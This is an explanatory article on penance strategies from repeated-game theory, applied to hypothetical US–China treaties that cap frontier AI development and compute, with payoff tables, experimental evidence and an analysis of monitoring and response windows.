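# Penance strategies: making the violator of an AI agreement compensate the victim

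## What is a penance strategy, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Under a penance strategy, a party that breaks an agreement takes a loss that benefits the party that kept it, and then both go back to keeping the agreement. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In artificial intelligence, it applies to agreements between states to limit how fast they develop the most capable AI systems, or how much computing power they use to do so.

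Suppose two powers have such an agreement, on terms like those of Plan A. In that scenario, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause frontier AI development from 2035 to 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and training runs take place only in audited clusters of chips (Gan 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*). Suppose also that two years into the two powers' agreement, inspectors find a cluster that one power never declared, with a half-finished training run on it.

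The government that kept the limits (the victim) can now drop them too and race. It can accept an apology, watch the violator shut the cluster down, and carry on as before. Or it can demand something of value before it resumes cooperation, perhaps part of the violator's compute quota, the amount of AI computing power the agreement lets it use. The usual threat is to race, but after a violation both governments will be inclined toward forgiveness, and a government that foresees this has little to fear from breaking the agreement.

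### Why the usual threat is weak

Game theorists model this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The table uses the payoffs from *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989), with the two moves relabeled as restraint and racing. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
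|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A scores one point more by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 3 instead of 2, and if B races, A gets 0 instead of −1. The same is true for B. Two states that play only once therefore both race and score 0, although they would each have scored 2 if both had held back.

When the states face this choice repeatedly, a state that races now can lose the other's restraint in later periods. How much that loss matters depends on the state's discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives the next period relative to this one. The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship continues. A government that expects AI progress to settle the contest within a year has a low δ. A payoff of 2 in every period from now on is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

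The states can deter cheating by threatening that if either ever deviates from the agreed restraint, both will race forever. This strategy is called grim trigger, and most discussion of AI agreements assumes its punishment, mutual racing. A cheater gets 3 once and 0 in every later period. Continued restraint yields 2/(1 − δ), which is at least 3 when δ is at least 1/3. By this calculation, even fairly impatient states could keep an AI agreement.

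The threat is also credible by the standard test, subgame perfection, which requires that no single player would want to back out once the punishment had started. Against a rival who is racing, a player who holds back gets −1 instead of the 0 from racing.

But two governments can talk to each other. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) imagine one player proposing after a breach to overlook it "just this once" and continue as before. The other has good reason to agree, since both would get 2 per period instead of 0. In their longer paper, Farrell and Maskin add that the threat itself is inconsistent, because it deters only players who believe that cooperation can last, and those players have no reason to abandon it over one past betrayal.

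The forgiveness temptation is the wish of both sides to skip a punishment that hurts them both. The victim shares this wish because permanent racing hurts it as much as the violator. The temptation weakens the agreement even before anyone has cheated. A government that expects forgiveness compares payoffs of 3, 2, 2, 2 for cheating with 2, 2, 2, 2 for complying, and it cheats. It then has the same reason to cheat again.

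With AI, the punishment would be mutual racing, which would be unusually unpleasant to carry out. In Gan's baseline, which borrows its figures from the AI Futures Project, full-speed development from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats these figures as inputs to a scenario, not estimates, and also works through a case that starts from 25 percent. At almost any risk in that range, a victim would be glad to be talked out of the punishment.

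In Gan's model, a victim that discovers the violation in time restarts development, because under the payoffs the model assumes, doing so is worth the added cost and risk. The model addresses what one government would do if it decided alone, whereas Farrell and Maskin's doubt is about what two governments would agree to together. Even if each government's separate incentives support a threat, the two may abandon it when they negotiate.

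An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the parties would never jointly prefer to cancel a punishment once it falls due. The weakest of Farrell and Maskin's formal versions requires that, among all the courses of play the agreement could lead to after any history of good or bad behavior, none is better for both players than another. Grim trigger fails this test because it can lead to either "restrain forever" or "race forever", and both players prefer restraint. Past behavior can still determine whether play follows a course that suits A or one that suits B, so a violator can be punished. But the punishment can't be a course that both players would give up for another one the agreement allows.

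This reasoning assumes competent negotiators who know each other's payoffs, and real governments may be less reasonable. A leader who has promised retaliation might race out of pride, or to impress third countries. That would make the usual threat more believable than the theory predicts, but it would also mean that the first serious breach ends the agreement and starts the race both sides signed it to avoid.

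### Asymmetric restraint and transfers

A penance strategy avoids the problem by using a punishment that the victim would rather enforce than waive. Penance is a punishment in which the violator bears a loss that leaves the victim at least as well off as under the agreement, after which restraint resumes. It can be asymmetric restraint or a transfer.

Under asymmetric restraint, the violator holds back for a while as the victim advances beyond the limits. If this lasts one period, the violator gets −1 and the victim gets 3 in the table, and then both go back to 2. The victim gets 3 by punishing and 2 by forgiving, so it punishes. The violator gets 3, −1, 2, 2 and so on, where an honest state would have got 2 throughout. By cheating, it gains 1 immediately and loses 3 one period later, which leaves it worse off whenever 3δ is greater than 1, so the threshold is again δ = 1/3. One period of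 penance thus deters cheating at the same degree of patience as a threat to race forever. Farrell and Maskin, who credit the game theorist van Damme with this finding, confirm that in the prisoner's dilemma, requiring punishments to be renegotiation-proof does not narrow the range of δ at which cooperation can last.

In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022) call a simple version of this strategy "Payback". Both players start by cooperating. If one defects alone, the victim defects until it sees the deviator cooperate, and the deviator cooperates to pay the victim back. Both then resume cooperation.

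Their main argument for Payback is that it limits the damage from mistakes. They reanalyzed an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each round had an 87.5 percent chance of leading to another, and in some treatments the computer flipped a player's intended move with probability 1/16 or 1/8. In the version where cooperation was most rewarding, two Payback players could expect 48 points each without errors, as could two grim-trigger players. With errors in one move out of eight, the expected score fell to 38.8 under Payback and to 19.6 under grim trigger, because a single slip sends grim-trigger players into permanent mutual defection. This result applies fairly directly to AI agreements if some breaches will be accidents, such as when a laboratory trains past the cap without its government's knowledge or somebody miscounts chips.

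The reanalysis is only suggestive evidence about how people behave. When Bigoni and colleagues added Payback to the strategies players might have been using, they estimated that 17 percent of players used it in the game without errors and between 7 and 15 percent in the games with errors. So some people seem to arrive at penance without anyone proposing it, but most do something else, and the experiment's designers had not set out to look for penance.

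With a transfer, both sides keep to the limits throughout, and the violator gives the victim money, chips, or part of its compute quota. Economists who study long-running business relationships know this arrangement well. In *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013), which analyzes repeated games with payments between the players, the deviator pays the other player a fine and normal play resumes immediately. If the violator in the table pays a fine f in the period after the breach, it ends that period with 2 − f and the victim ends it with 2 + f. The fine deters cheating if δ times f is at least 1, the one-time gain from cheating, so deterring a state with a δ of 0.9 requires a fine of about 1.1.

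A transfer also wastes less than asymmetric restraint. When both sides restrain themselves, their payoffs add up to 4, whether or not one pays the other. Under asymmetric restraint they add up to 2, so some of what the violator loses does not go to the victim. In AI, the victim's period of unrestrained development could also be dangerous.

Fines of this kind are easiest to analyze when somebody can enforce them. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) examines games in which players first sign a contract requiring anyone who defects to pay the others. With two players, such a contract always leaves mutual cooperation as the only equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither player would want to change their choice alone. Two rival powers have no court that could collect the fine, so a penance clause between states works only if the violator prefers paying to walking away. The table alone does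 not guarantee that for every size of fine.

The definition requires the victim to be "at least as well off as under the agreement" only from the punishment onward, compared with continued restraint. The victim need not recover what it lost in the breach. In the table, the victim lost 3 when the other side cheated (it got −1 instead of 2), and one period of asymmetric restraint gives back only 1. So a victim can have good reason to carry out the punishment and still finish worse off than if nobody had cheated. Fully compensating the victim would require giving it more, which isn't necessary for deterrence alone.

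Deeper inspection is a borderline case. Suppose the violator must admit inspectors to sites that the agreement had left closed. This clearly harms the violator, since inspectors may learn things unrelated to the treaty. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. Whether the victim gains is harder to say. If the extra access only restores the confidence that the hidden cluster destroyed, the victim is back where the agreement had already put it, and it may be paying for more inspectors as well. If the access makes monitoring cheaper for years, or yields knowledge that the victim values for its own sake, the victim benefits as penance requires. Whether deeper inspection counts as penance therefore depends on what the inspectors see and who pays them.

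### Where US–China talks stand in December 2026

The United States and China, which any such agreement would have to include, have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit anything. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed that the two governments notify each other of serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and that the American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks.

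The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's official account had one line on the subject (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said in an interview that both leaders want humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The same article mentions a further meeting between the two leaders in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

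None of this caps training or computing power or provides for inspectors. The tools for checking a cap are unfinished too. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes verification mechanisms of varying maturity that need more research and testing before the two countries could settle on any. Penance is therefore a proposed clause for a treaty that nobody has yet drafted. The incident channel does bear on the case for penance, though, because the temptation to forgive depends on the two sides being able to talk after a breach, and Washington and Beijing have now agreed to set up a line they could use for this.

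## Why would the victim collect the payment instead of forgiving?

A punishment will reliably be carried out only if the victim would gain nothing by cancelling it. The violator must also lose more from the punishment than it gained by cheating, but not so much that it would rather race forever than accept the punishment. Farrell and Maskin worked out which situations allow such a punishment.

### What the punishment has to do

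Their theorem is about weak renegotiation-proofness, the test that grim trigger fails. Suppose an agreement gives players i and j average payoffs of vᵢ and vⱼ per period, and each could guarantee itself only less than this on its own. In the table of restraint and racing, each state gets 2 under the agreement and can guarantee itself only 0, by racing. To punish i, the players play some pair of moves, aⁱ, for a number of periods and then return to the agreement.

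Let gⱼ(aⁱ) be what j gets in each period of the punishment. Let cᵢ(aⁱ) be i's cheating payoff: the most i could get in such a period by making its own best move against j's punishing move, instead of the move the punishment requires. Farrell and Maskin prove that an agreement can be weakly renegotiation-proof, for δ close enough to 1, if each player has a punishment that satisfies

cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ and gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ.

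The inequality for the violator, cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ, means that the violator gets less than its agreed payoff even if it resists the punishment as well as it can. Otherwise the punishment would not deter it. The inequality for the victim, gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ, means that the victim does at least as well in each period of punishment as it would by forgiving. These conditions are also nearly necessary, because any agreement that is weakly renegotiation-proof at some δ has punishments that satisfy them, except that cᵢ(aⁱ) may equal vᵢ.

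The payoffs in the restraint-and-racing table easily pass this test. To punish A, A restrains while B races. B then gets 3, more than the agreed 2. If A resists, the most it can get is 0, by racing too, which is less than the agreed 2. The same holds for punishing B, with the roles reversed.

Farrell at first conjectured, in notes from 1983, that only constant mutual defection would survive renegotiation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If so, two AI powers able to renegotiate could not have sustained any agreement on restraint. Van Damme disproved the conjecture in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989). If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives both of them more than they could secure alone, and the player who carries out the punishment profits from it. Farrell and Maskin withdrew the earlier claim in a reply published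 the same year and presented their theorem as a generalization of van Damme's observation.

### One round of penance, step by step

Suppose A has cheated and now owes one round of penance, in the form of asymmetric restraint. Its total payoff from the start of that round is

P = −1 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = −1 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

A could refuse and race as well, which would give it 0 in that period instead of −1. But under Farrell and Maskin's rules, a violator that resists its punishment has to start it again, so A would owe the same round of penance in the next period. Refusing once is therefore worth 0 + δP, while accepting is worth P. Since δ is less than 1, A prefers to accept when P is positive and is indifferent when P is 0. The condition P ≥ 0 works out to 2δ ≥ 1 − δ, or δ ≥ 1/3.

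One round of penance also begins to deter cheating at a δ of 1/3. The two thresholds are equal because racing gains a state exactly 1 point in this table, whether the other side is restraining (3 instead of 2) or racing (0 instead of −1). In both cases the state then gets −1 instead of 2 in the next period. With other payoffs the thresholds can differ. If a state that restrained against a racing rival got −2 instead of −1, one round of penance would begin to deter cheating at a δ of 1/4, but a violator would submit to it only at a δ of 1/2 or more.

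Penance does as well here as permanent racing because it is as harsh as any threat can be. A state can always race, and racing never gives it less than 0, so no threat can push its total below 0. At δ = 1/3, one round of penance brings the violator's total to exactly 0.

For more patient states, one round is much milder than permanent racing. With δ = 0.9, the totals from the period after A's breach are:

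| Response to A's breach | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| B forgives | 20 | 20 |
| One round of penance | 17 | 21 |
| Ten rounds of penance | 0.5 | 26.5 |
| Both race forever | 0 | 0 |

If A owes one round of penance and proposes forgiveness, B would drop from 21 to 20, and it has no reason to agree.

One round of penance deters cheating by only a fairly thin margin, though. A state that cheats and then does one round gets 3 + 0.9 × 17 = 18.3, against 20 for complying, so a government that overestimated the gain from cheating by 2 points would cheat. Longer penance widens the margin, and the victim doesn't object because it gains in every round. But the violator has to accept it too. With T rounds, its total from the start of the penance is (3δᵀ − 1)/(1 − δ), so it submits only if δᵀ is at least 1/3. At δ = 0.9, it would accept up to ten rounds, but would rather race forever than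 accept eleven.

Farrell and Maskin choose the length of a punishment in a similar way. For very patient players, they add the violator's highest possible payoff in a single period to its payoffs during the punishment, and require the sum to be less than the agreement would have given it over the same time. Here one round of punishment is enough, because the violator gets 3 − 1 = 2 over two periods, while restraint would have given it 4.

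Penance strategies also include a rule for a victim that does not collect. If B holds back when it is supposed to race, A's penance ends and B's own punishment begins. This rule is almost unnecessary in the prisoner's dilemma, since B already prefers the 3 it gets from racing to the 2 it gets from holding back. It matters in games where punishing takes sustained effort, such as when a firm has to flood the market to hurt a rival but would earn more that day by producing less. In those games, the threat of being punished next keeps the victim punishing. The rule deters a victim from easing off on its own, but it would not prevent both sides from agreeing to forgive. The victim's gain from collecting has to be large enough to prevent that.

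### Games in which penance works less well

Farrell and Maskin regard the prisoner's dilemma as an unusually favorable case. In most games, hurting the violator also lowers the victim's payoff. Here, the punishment holds the violator to 0, the lowest payoff anyone can force on it, and gives the victim 3, which is more than the victim could average under any agreement that leaves both sides better off than racing.

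The main example is Cournot duopoly, the standard model of two firms that each choose how much to produce. The price is 2 minus total output, production is free, and the two firms together can earn at most 1. Sufficiently patient firms that cannot renegotiate can sustain any division of that profit in which both get something. If they can renegotiate, each firm must get more than 1/9 and less than 8/9.

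A party that gets very little from an agreement has little to lose, so the side that gets a lot must give up a lot to punish it. Suppose firm 1's share is 0.05 and firm 2's is 0.95. If firm 1 cheats, firm 2 has to produce about 1.55 to keep firm 1's best reply from earning even 0.05. At that output firm 2 earns at most 0.69, far less than its agreed 0.95, so it would rather forgive. An equal split avoids this problem. Firm 1 stays idle for a while, firm 2 produces 1 and earns the whole profit, and firm 1 could get no more than 0.25 by resisting. A lopsided treaty would presumably have the same problem as the unequal split.

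If the firms compete on price instead (Bertrand duopoly), each needs about 31.8% of the profit. The violator can slightly undercut any fixed price at which the victim earns money, and take the sale. The victim can punish only by setting its price at random, so that the violator can't tell what price to undercut.

Penance achieves nothing in Farrell and Maskin's version of stone-scissors-paper, where a win is worth 1 and a loss or tie is worth 0. Players who choose at random each win a third of the time. Taking turns to win would give them 1/2 each, and patient players could keep this up if they couldn't renegotiate. But whatever the victim plays, the violator's best reply would win at least as often as the victim could. So the victim can't hold the violator below an agreed share and still get that share itself. Both players would therefore want to cancel any punishment harsh enough to deter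 violations, which leaves them with a third each.

Such total failures are rare. For almost any choice of payoffs, very patient players have at least one weakly renegotiation-proof agreement for which no other outcome would be better for both. But that agreement may divide the gains in a way one of them dislikes.

### Why the weak version may not be enough

Weak renegotiation-proofness compares only the courses of play within one agreement. Two states that race in every period, whatever happens, pass the test because they have only one course of play and nothing to compare it with. The economist Debraj Ray gives a starker example in his 2006 lecture notes, also titled *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. Two players can get 8 each, and neither would gain by departing from that outcome on their own. An agreement that always gives them either 1 and 2 or 2 and 1 still passes, because neither pair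 is better for both players than the other. It is hard to believe that players who can talk to each other would keep to this agreement when both could get 8.

An agreement is strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and never prescribes play that is worse for both players than another agreement that passes the weak test. For very patient firms in Cournot duopoly, this narrows the range of possible shares from 1/9 to 8/9 down to 1/4 to 3/4. Punishing a firm whose share is below 1/4 would take so much output that it would destroy part of the joint profit, and the firms could find another agreement that both preferred to the punishment. In Bertrand duopoly, very patient firms have no strongly renegotiation-proof agreement.

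Farrell and Maskin point out that the strong version may also be too strict. It rejects an agreement because a better one exists, even if the players would abandon the better one after comparing it with something else. Farrell and Maskin think passing the strong test is sufficient for an agreement to be credible, but not necessary.

Penance in the prisoner's dilemma passes both. While A restrains and B races, the states get −1 and 3, and no other outcome in the table would make one of them better off without hurting the other. This is true only because the model has no side payments. Skipping the round of penance would give A 3 more points and B 1 fewer. If A could pay B, any payment between 1 and 3 points would leave both better off than the penance.

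A deal like that can make cheating profitable if the payment is too small. Suppose δ is 0.9 and B lets A off for 1.05. Discounted to the period of the breach, the payment costs A about 0.95, less than the 1 point it gained by cheating. A state that expected to settle on such terms would cheat. When payments are possible, it is therefore safer to make a payment the punishment from the start and to set it high enough to deter cheating. If the payment is worth as much to B as it costs A, no renegotiation can then help both, because B loses whatever A saves.

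All of this assumes that both players can see who cheated. Barton (2026), in *(Ab)using Indifference*, studies repeated games in which the players see only imperfect signals of each other's behavior and have slightly different preferences that nobody else knows exactly. Many models of such games assume that everyone's behavior depends on signals that all can see. In these equilibria, a guilty player has to act the same way as an innocent one after the same signal, so Barton concludes that they "preclude atonement". If the signal shows that somebody cheated but not who, no agreement of this kind that treats the players alike is renegotiation-proof. In the case of penance, if nobody knows who owes it, an even-handed punishment has to fall on both players, and both will want to drop it. The result does not extend to equilibria in which players act on their private beliefs about each other, which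 Barton argues deserve more study.

### Do people really cancel punishments?

Cooper and Kühn (2014) tested this in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* by having students play a pricing game with two periods. In the first period, two players who both set a high price earned 60 each, but if one undercut the other with a medium price, the one who undercut earned 114 and the other lost 24. In the second period, they earned 120 each if both set a high price, 90 each if both set a medium price, and 30 each if both set a low price.

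Two players who stuck to High throughout earned 180 points each. A player who cheated in the first period earned 144 if both then chose Low as punishment, and 234 if both chose High. Cheating was therefore profitable only if it went unpunished, but punishing it lowered the victim's own earnings by 90 points. Penance was impossible in this game because every stable outcome of the second period gave both players the same payoff.

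The students played 20 rounds against changing opponents, the first ten without any communication. By the tenth, only 4 percent still chose High in the first period. Then 64 of them could chat before each game, and another 76 could chat both before the game and between its two periods. In 89 percent of the conversations after a one-sided breach, someone proposed that both choose High anyway. Both players then chose High in 64 percent of the pairs that heard this proposal, compared with 14 percent of the pairs that did not. In the last five rounds, 75 percent of the cheated players who could talk after the breach chose High in the second period, compared with 39 percent of those who could not.

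This is good evidence that victims are tempted to forgive. People who could talk after a breach proposed forgiveness almost every time, and they often dropped the punishment. Toward the end, players in this group who broke an agreement earned on average 35 points more than those who kept it.

According to the theory, nobody should then have cooperated in the first period. Yet cooperation was higher and steadier in this group than in any other. Cooper and Kühn attribute this to scolding. Cheated players told the other player off 73 percent of the time, often in language the instructions had forbidden, and the researchers guess that most students kept their word to avoid this. Of the 76 students, 56 were never scolded, and they broke 2 percent of their agreements. The other 20 broke 49 percent, and their rate rose slightly after a scolding, to 52 percent.

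The division is partly circular, since students who rarely cheat rarely give anyone cause to scold them. But other experiments fit the explanation. When Cooper and Kühn replaced the free chat with a fixed menu of messages, which left no way to insult anyone, the chance to renegotiate no longer raised cooperation. In a similar experiment with limited messages, Andersson and Wengström found that the chance to renegotiate lowered cooperation.

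Relying on scolding between governments would be risky. Cooper and Kühn themselves doubt that it would work as well between companies, where people make decisions in groups and may care more about their colleagues than about an outsider's anger. A government that has hidden a training run is probably also more like the 20 students who kept cheating than the 56 who hardly ever did, so the punishment has to leave it materially worse off.

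Evidence from games with imperfect information is more mixed. In *An Experimental Study of Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Embrey, Frechette and Stacchetti, 2016), pairs of people worked repeatedly on a joint project. Each person chose how much costly effort to put in. More effort made success more likely, but each could see only whether the project had succeeded, not what the other had chosen. Before choosing, they could agree on a non-binding plan, including what to do after a success or a failure. The versions with two effort levels had 77 participants.

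Some versions added a medium effort level. The researchers used the economist David Pearce's definition of renegotiation-proofness, under which players accept a harsh punishment only if every other workable arrangement would also require one at least as harsh. Partners can sustain medium effort with milder punishments than high effort requires. Adding medium effort should therefore make players stop believing in the harsher punishments, so that the most effort they can sustain drops from high to medium. But people rarely chose medium effort.

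The theory predicted the punishments themselves better. In games where it called for short punishments, more of the cooperative players used forgiving strategies. Grim trigger was also rare in the versions with two effort levels, at an estimated 6 percent of strategies. More complicated strategies that begin by cooperating, and either wait before punishing or return to cooperation afterwards, made up 33 percent. But this needn't mean that players were thinking about renegotiation, since people may be lenient simply because a project can fail through bad luck.

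The theory has so far found less support when there are more than two players. *Renegotiation Proofness and Climate Agreements* reports an experiment that tested two of the theory's odder predictions about environmental treaties: that countries cooperate more when contributing costs more, and that the number of cooperators does not depend on the size of the group. The experiment found very little support for either.

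## Does the result carry over to a race in AI?

Whether penance works depends on the payoffs, and the payoffs in the restraint-and-racing table have nothing to do with AI. Gan's model of an AI pause uses payoffs based on three things a government might care about in an AI race: surviving it, controlling its outcome, and the cost of development.

Two countries, a leader and a follower, each choose to pause or advance. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole strategic control is worth another 4. If both make the same choice, each expects half of the control. If only one advances, it takes all of it. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A catastrophe would destroy the value of both survival and control. Its probability is 0.1 if neither country advances, 0.2 if one does and 0.4 if both do.

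| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the other waits | (1 − 0.2) × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both restrain themselves | (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | (1 − 0.4) × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits and the other advances | (1 − 0.2) × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The payoffs are in the same order as in the earlier table, so this is also a prisoner's dilemma. Gan concedes that the values of 1 and 4 are not based on evidence, so the exact payoffs matter less than their order and how easily a different value would change that order.

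### One round of penance with these payoffs

Gan solves the game for a single round of decisions that ends in a final outcome, and does not analyze repeated renewals. The scenario in which the two countries earn these payoffs again every period is an illustration, not a result of the model. It also assumes that a country that cheats gains an advantage for one period rather than winning the whole contest.

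Suppose the follower has cheated for a period and now owes one round of penance, in which it waits while the leader advances. The leader gets 3.2 by collecting the penance and 2.5 by forgiving it, so it collects. Collecting gives the leader extra control worth 1.4 after allowing for the higher risk, but it also adds 0.6 in development costs and loses the leader 0.1 because its own survival is less likely.

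The follower gets 0.6 during the penance. By racing instead it would get 1.0, but it would still owe the penance in the next period. If it refuses, it gains 0.4 now and loses 1.9 a period later, when it gets 0.6 from waiting instead of 2.5 from restraint. It accepts the penance if δ is at least 0.4/1.9, or about 0.21. If it cheats, it gains 0.7 and loses the same 1.9 a period later, so one round of penance deters cheating if δ is at least 0.7/1.9, or about 0.37.

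A threat to race forever would deter cheating by governments with a δ of at least 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. In Farrell and Maskin's table, penance had the same threshold as this threat, but here one round of penance is slightly too mild for governments with a δ between 0.32 and 0.37. Two rounds would be too harsh, because a violator would refuse them unless its δ were at least 0.46. Adding a payment of 0.3 to the single round lowers its threshold to that of the threat to race forever.

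These thresholds change fairly little if a catastrophe also ends the relationship, so that each future period counts only if both countries survive until then. The violator accepts penance when δ is at least about 0.22. One round of penance deters violations from about 0.35, and permanent racing still deters them from about 0.32.

On these numbers, the game theory carries over to any two governments that expect their relationship to last. As before, both would do better if the violator paid the victim an amount between 0.7, which the victim gains from asymmetric restraint, and 1.9, which the violator loses from it. At a δ of 0.9, a payment of about 0.78 is enough to deter cheating. A payment is also safer. When the victim advances alone, the risk of catastrophe doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 for everyone, including countries that never signed the agreement. A period of cheating followed by a period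 of penance carries a 36 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 19 percent for two periods of restraint. If the violator pays instead and both countries stay within the limits, the risk in the second period returns to 0.1.

### A victim that would rather not race

The leader collects in this example because it values strategic control highly. The table below repeats Gan's calculation for governments that value control less, with everything else unchanged.

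| Outcome for a country | Control worth 4 | Control worth 2.4 | Control worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It advances and the other waits | 3.2 | 1.92 | 1.2 |
| Both restrain themselves | 2.5 | 1.78 | 1.375 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| It waits and the other advances | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A government that values control at 1.5 gets 1.2 by advancing alone and 1.375 under mutual restraint. If a violator offered to stand still and let this government race ahead, it would decline, because the danger and expense outweigh the prize. Its threat to race is also not credible, because it gets 0.25 by joining a rival that is already advancing and 0.6 by waiting. Such a government would never cheat, so the case matters when its rival values control more highly and might cheat.

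The victim prefers to forgive only when control is worth less than 2, but its threat to race is not credible once that value falls below about 2.67. Between these values, as in the column for 2.4, the victim would advance while the violator stood still, but would not race if the violator refused to stand still.

Only a transfer could compensate the victim that values control at 1.5. If it receives money or chips while both sides stay within the limits, it has 1.375 plus the payment, and forgiving would mean giving up the payment. The victim therefore has a reason to collect. But if the violator knows the victim won't race, it can refuse to pay and keep its hidden cluster, unless the victim already holds the payment as a deposit.

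There is some reason to think real governments could be like this. Gan's probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 are less extreme than those in the scenario behind the model, where a full 36-month pause carries a 2.3 percent chance of catastrophe and an immediate race carries 80 percent. With the scenario's figures, the leader would rather keep waiting than race in response to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The leader's threat to race becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less likely to end in catastrophe.

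A second model, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), also produces a similar victim, but for different reasons. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. Racing improves a country's chance of getting there first, but a racing country that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system. Depending on how bad that would be and how far ahead the frontrunner is, the countries both pause, both race, or pause only if they trust each other. In the remaining case, which the paper calls Subversion, the frontrunner is the victim because it pauses while the laggard races.

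Their formulas show how this can happen. Suppose the frontrunner has a 73 percent chance of winning an even contest, uncertainty about the technology is moderate, and the winner takes the whole prize. If the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, its chance falls to 56 percent, but any win is safe. It prefers to pause as long as losing control would be at least 0.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard keeps racing until that ratio reaches about 1.6. If losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good, the frontrunner therefore pauses, the laggard races, and the threat of retaliation has no effect. This frontrunner would also pause if the laggard did, so it would not benefit from a turn at racing alone.

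Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone but would race if its rival did. The threat to race is then credible, but letting the victim race while the violator holds back would again be a poor reward, since the victim doesn't want to race alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. They argue that racing is not in a state's own interest, partly because it makes the state's opponents more likely to race.

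Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees, at least about a race that has already begun. In this model, the second country suffers the catastrophe whether or not it joins the race, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. The prize for being first still does, and both countries rush to deploy systems that they themselves consider bad bets.

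The two views differ over how much danger a second racer adds. In Gan's example, the second racer doubles the risk from 0.2 to 0.4, which is much of why the victim hesitates. If the second racer added no risk, a victim would respond to a breakout by racing whenever it valued control at more than 1.5. Some added risk seems likely because a second program could also go wrong, but the doubling is an assumption. It would be unwise to design an agreement that works only if the victim is eager to race. A transfer is safer because a victim reluctant to race would still want it.

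### When the breach settles the race

All of this depends on there being a next period, and in Gan's own game there may not be one. A breakout that the other country fails to discover in time ends the game. No punishment can follow, because the violator already has what it wanted and the victim has nothing left to withhold. Tan similarly assumes that whoever comes second in the race ends up with almost nothing.

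Penance therefore has to happen within the response window, the time a country has to answer a secret advance before that advance becomes decisive. Gan measures this window by how long a secretly advancing follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The follower starts six months behind, close to the actual gap between American and Chinese models, which Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts at around seven months. Catching up takes 12 months because at first 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes.

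The window shrinks even if both countries obey the agreement. Their AI systems don't advance, but their stock of chips keeps growing, doubling every six months in the example, so a secret program that starts later has more computing power and needs less time. Once both countries have complied for a year, the window is down to 8.61 months, and a year later it is only 5.74.

With a shorter window, inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more. If they catch a cheater in time, the race resumes and the cheater gets 1.0. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2. Since complying yields 2.5, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and will spend no more than that on monitoring. In the example, that is enough to reach the 32 percent chance as long as the window is at least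 6.89 months. The window falls below that length at month 18.9, after which the two countries can no longer sustain the agreement.

A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter a government that calculates correctly. A government that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of succeeding, after which nobody can collect anything from it.

Gan's game doesn't allow penance, because a country can't stop once it has begun to advance, and there are no payments. Suppose instead that a violator caught in time gives up its head start, returns to restraint and pays the victim. It would pay up to 1.5, which would leave it with the 1.0 it could get by racing. The payment needed to deter cheating depends on how likely inspectors are to catch the violator. The table takes the windows from Gan and assumes that both countries spend as much on monitoring as they would ever agree to.

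| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Chance of catching a cheater in time | Smallest payment that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 49% | 0.74 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 43% | 0.91 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 38% | 1.14 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 33% | 1.45 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 27% | 1.86 |

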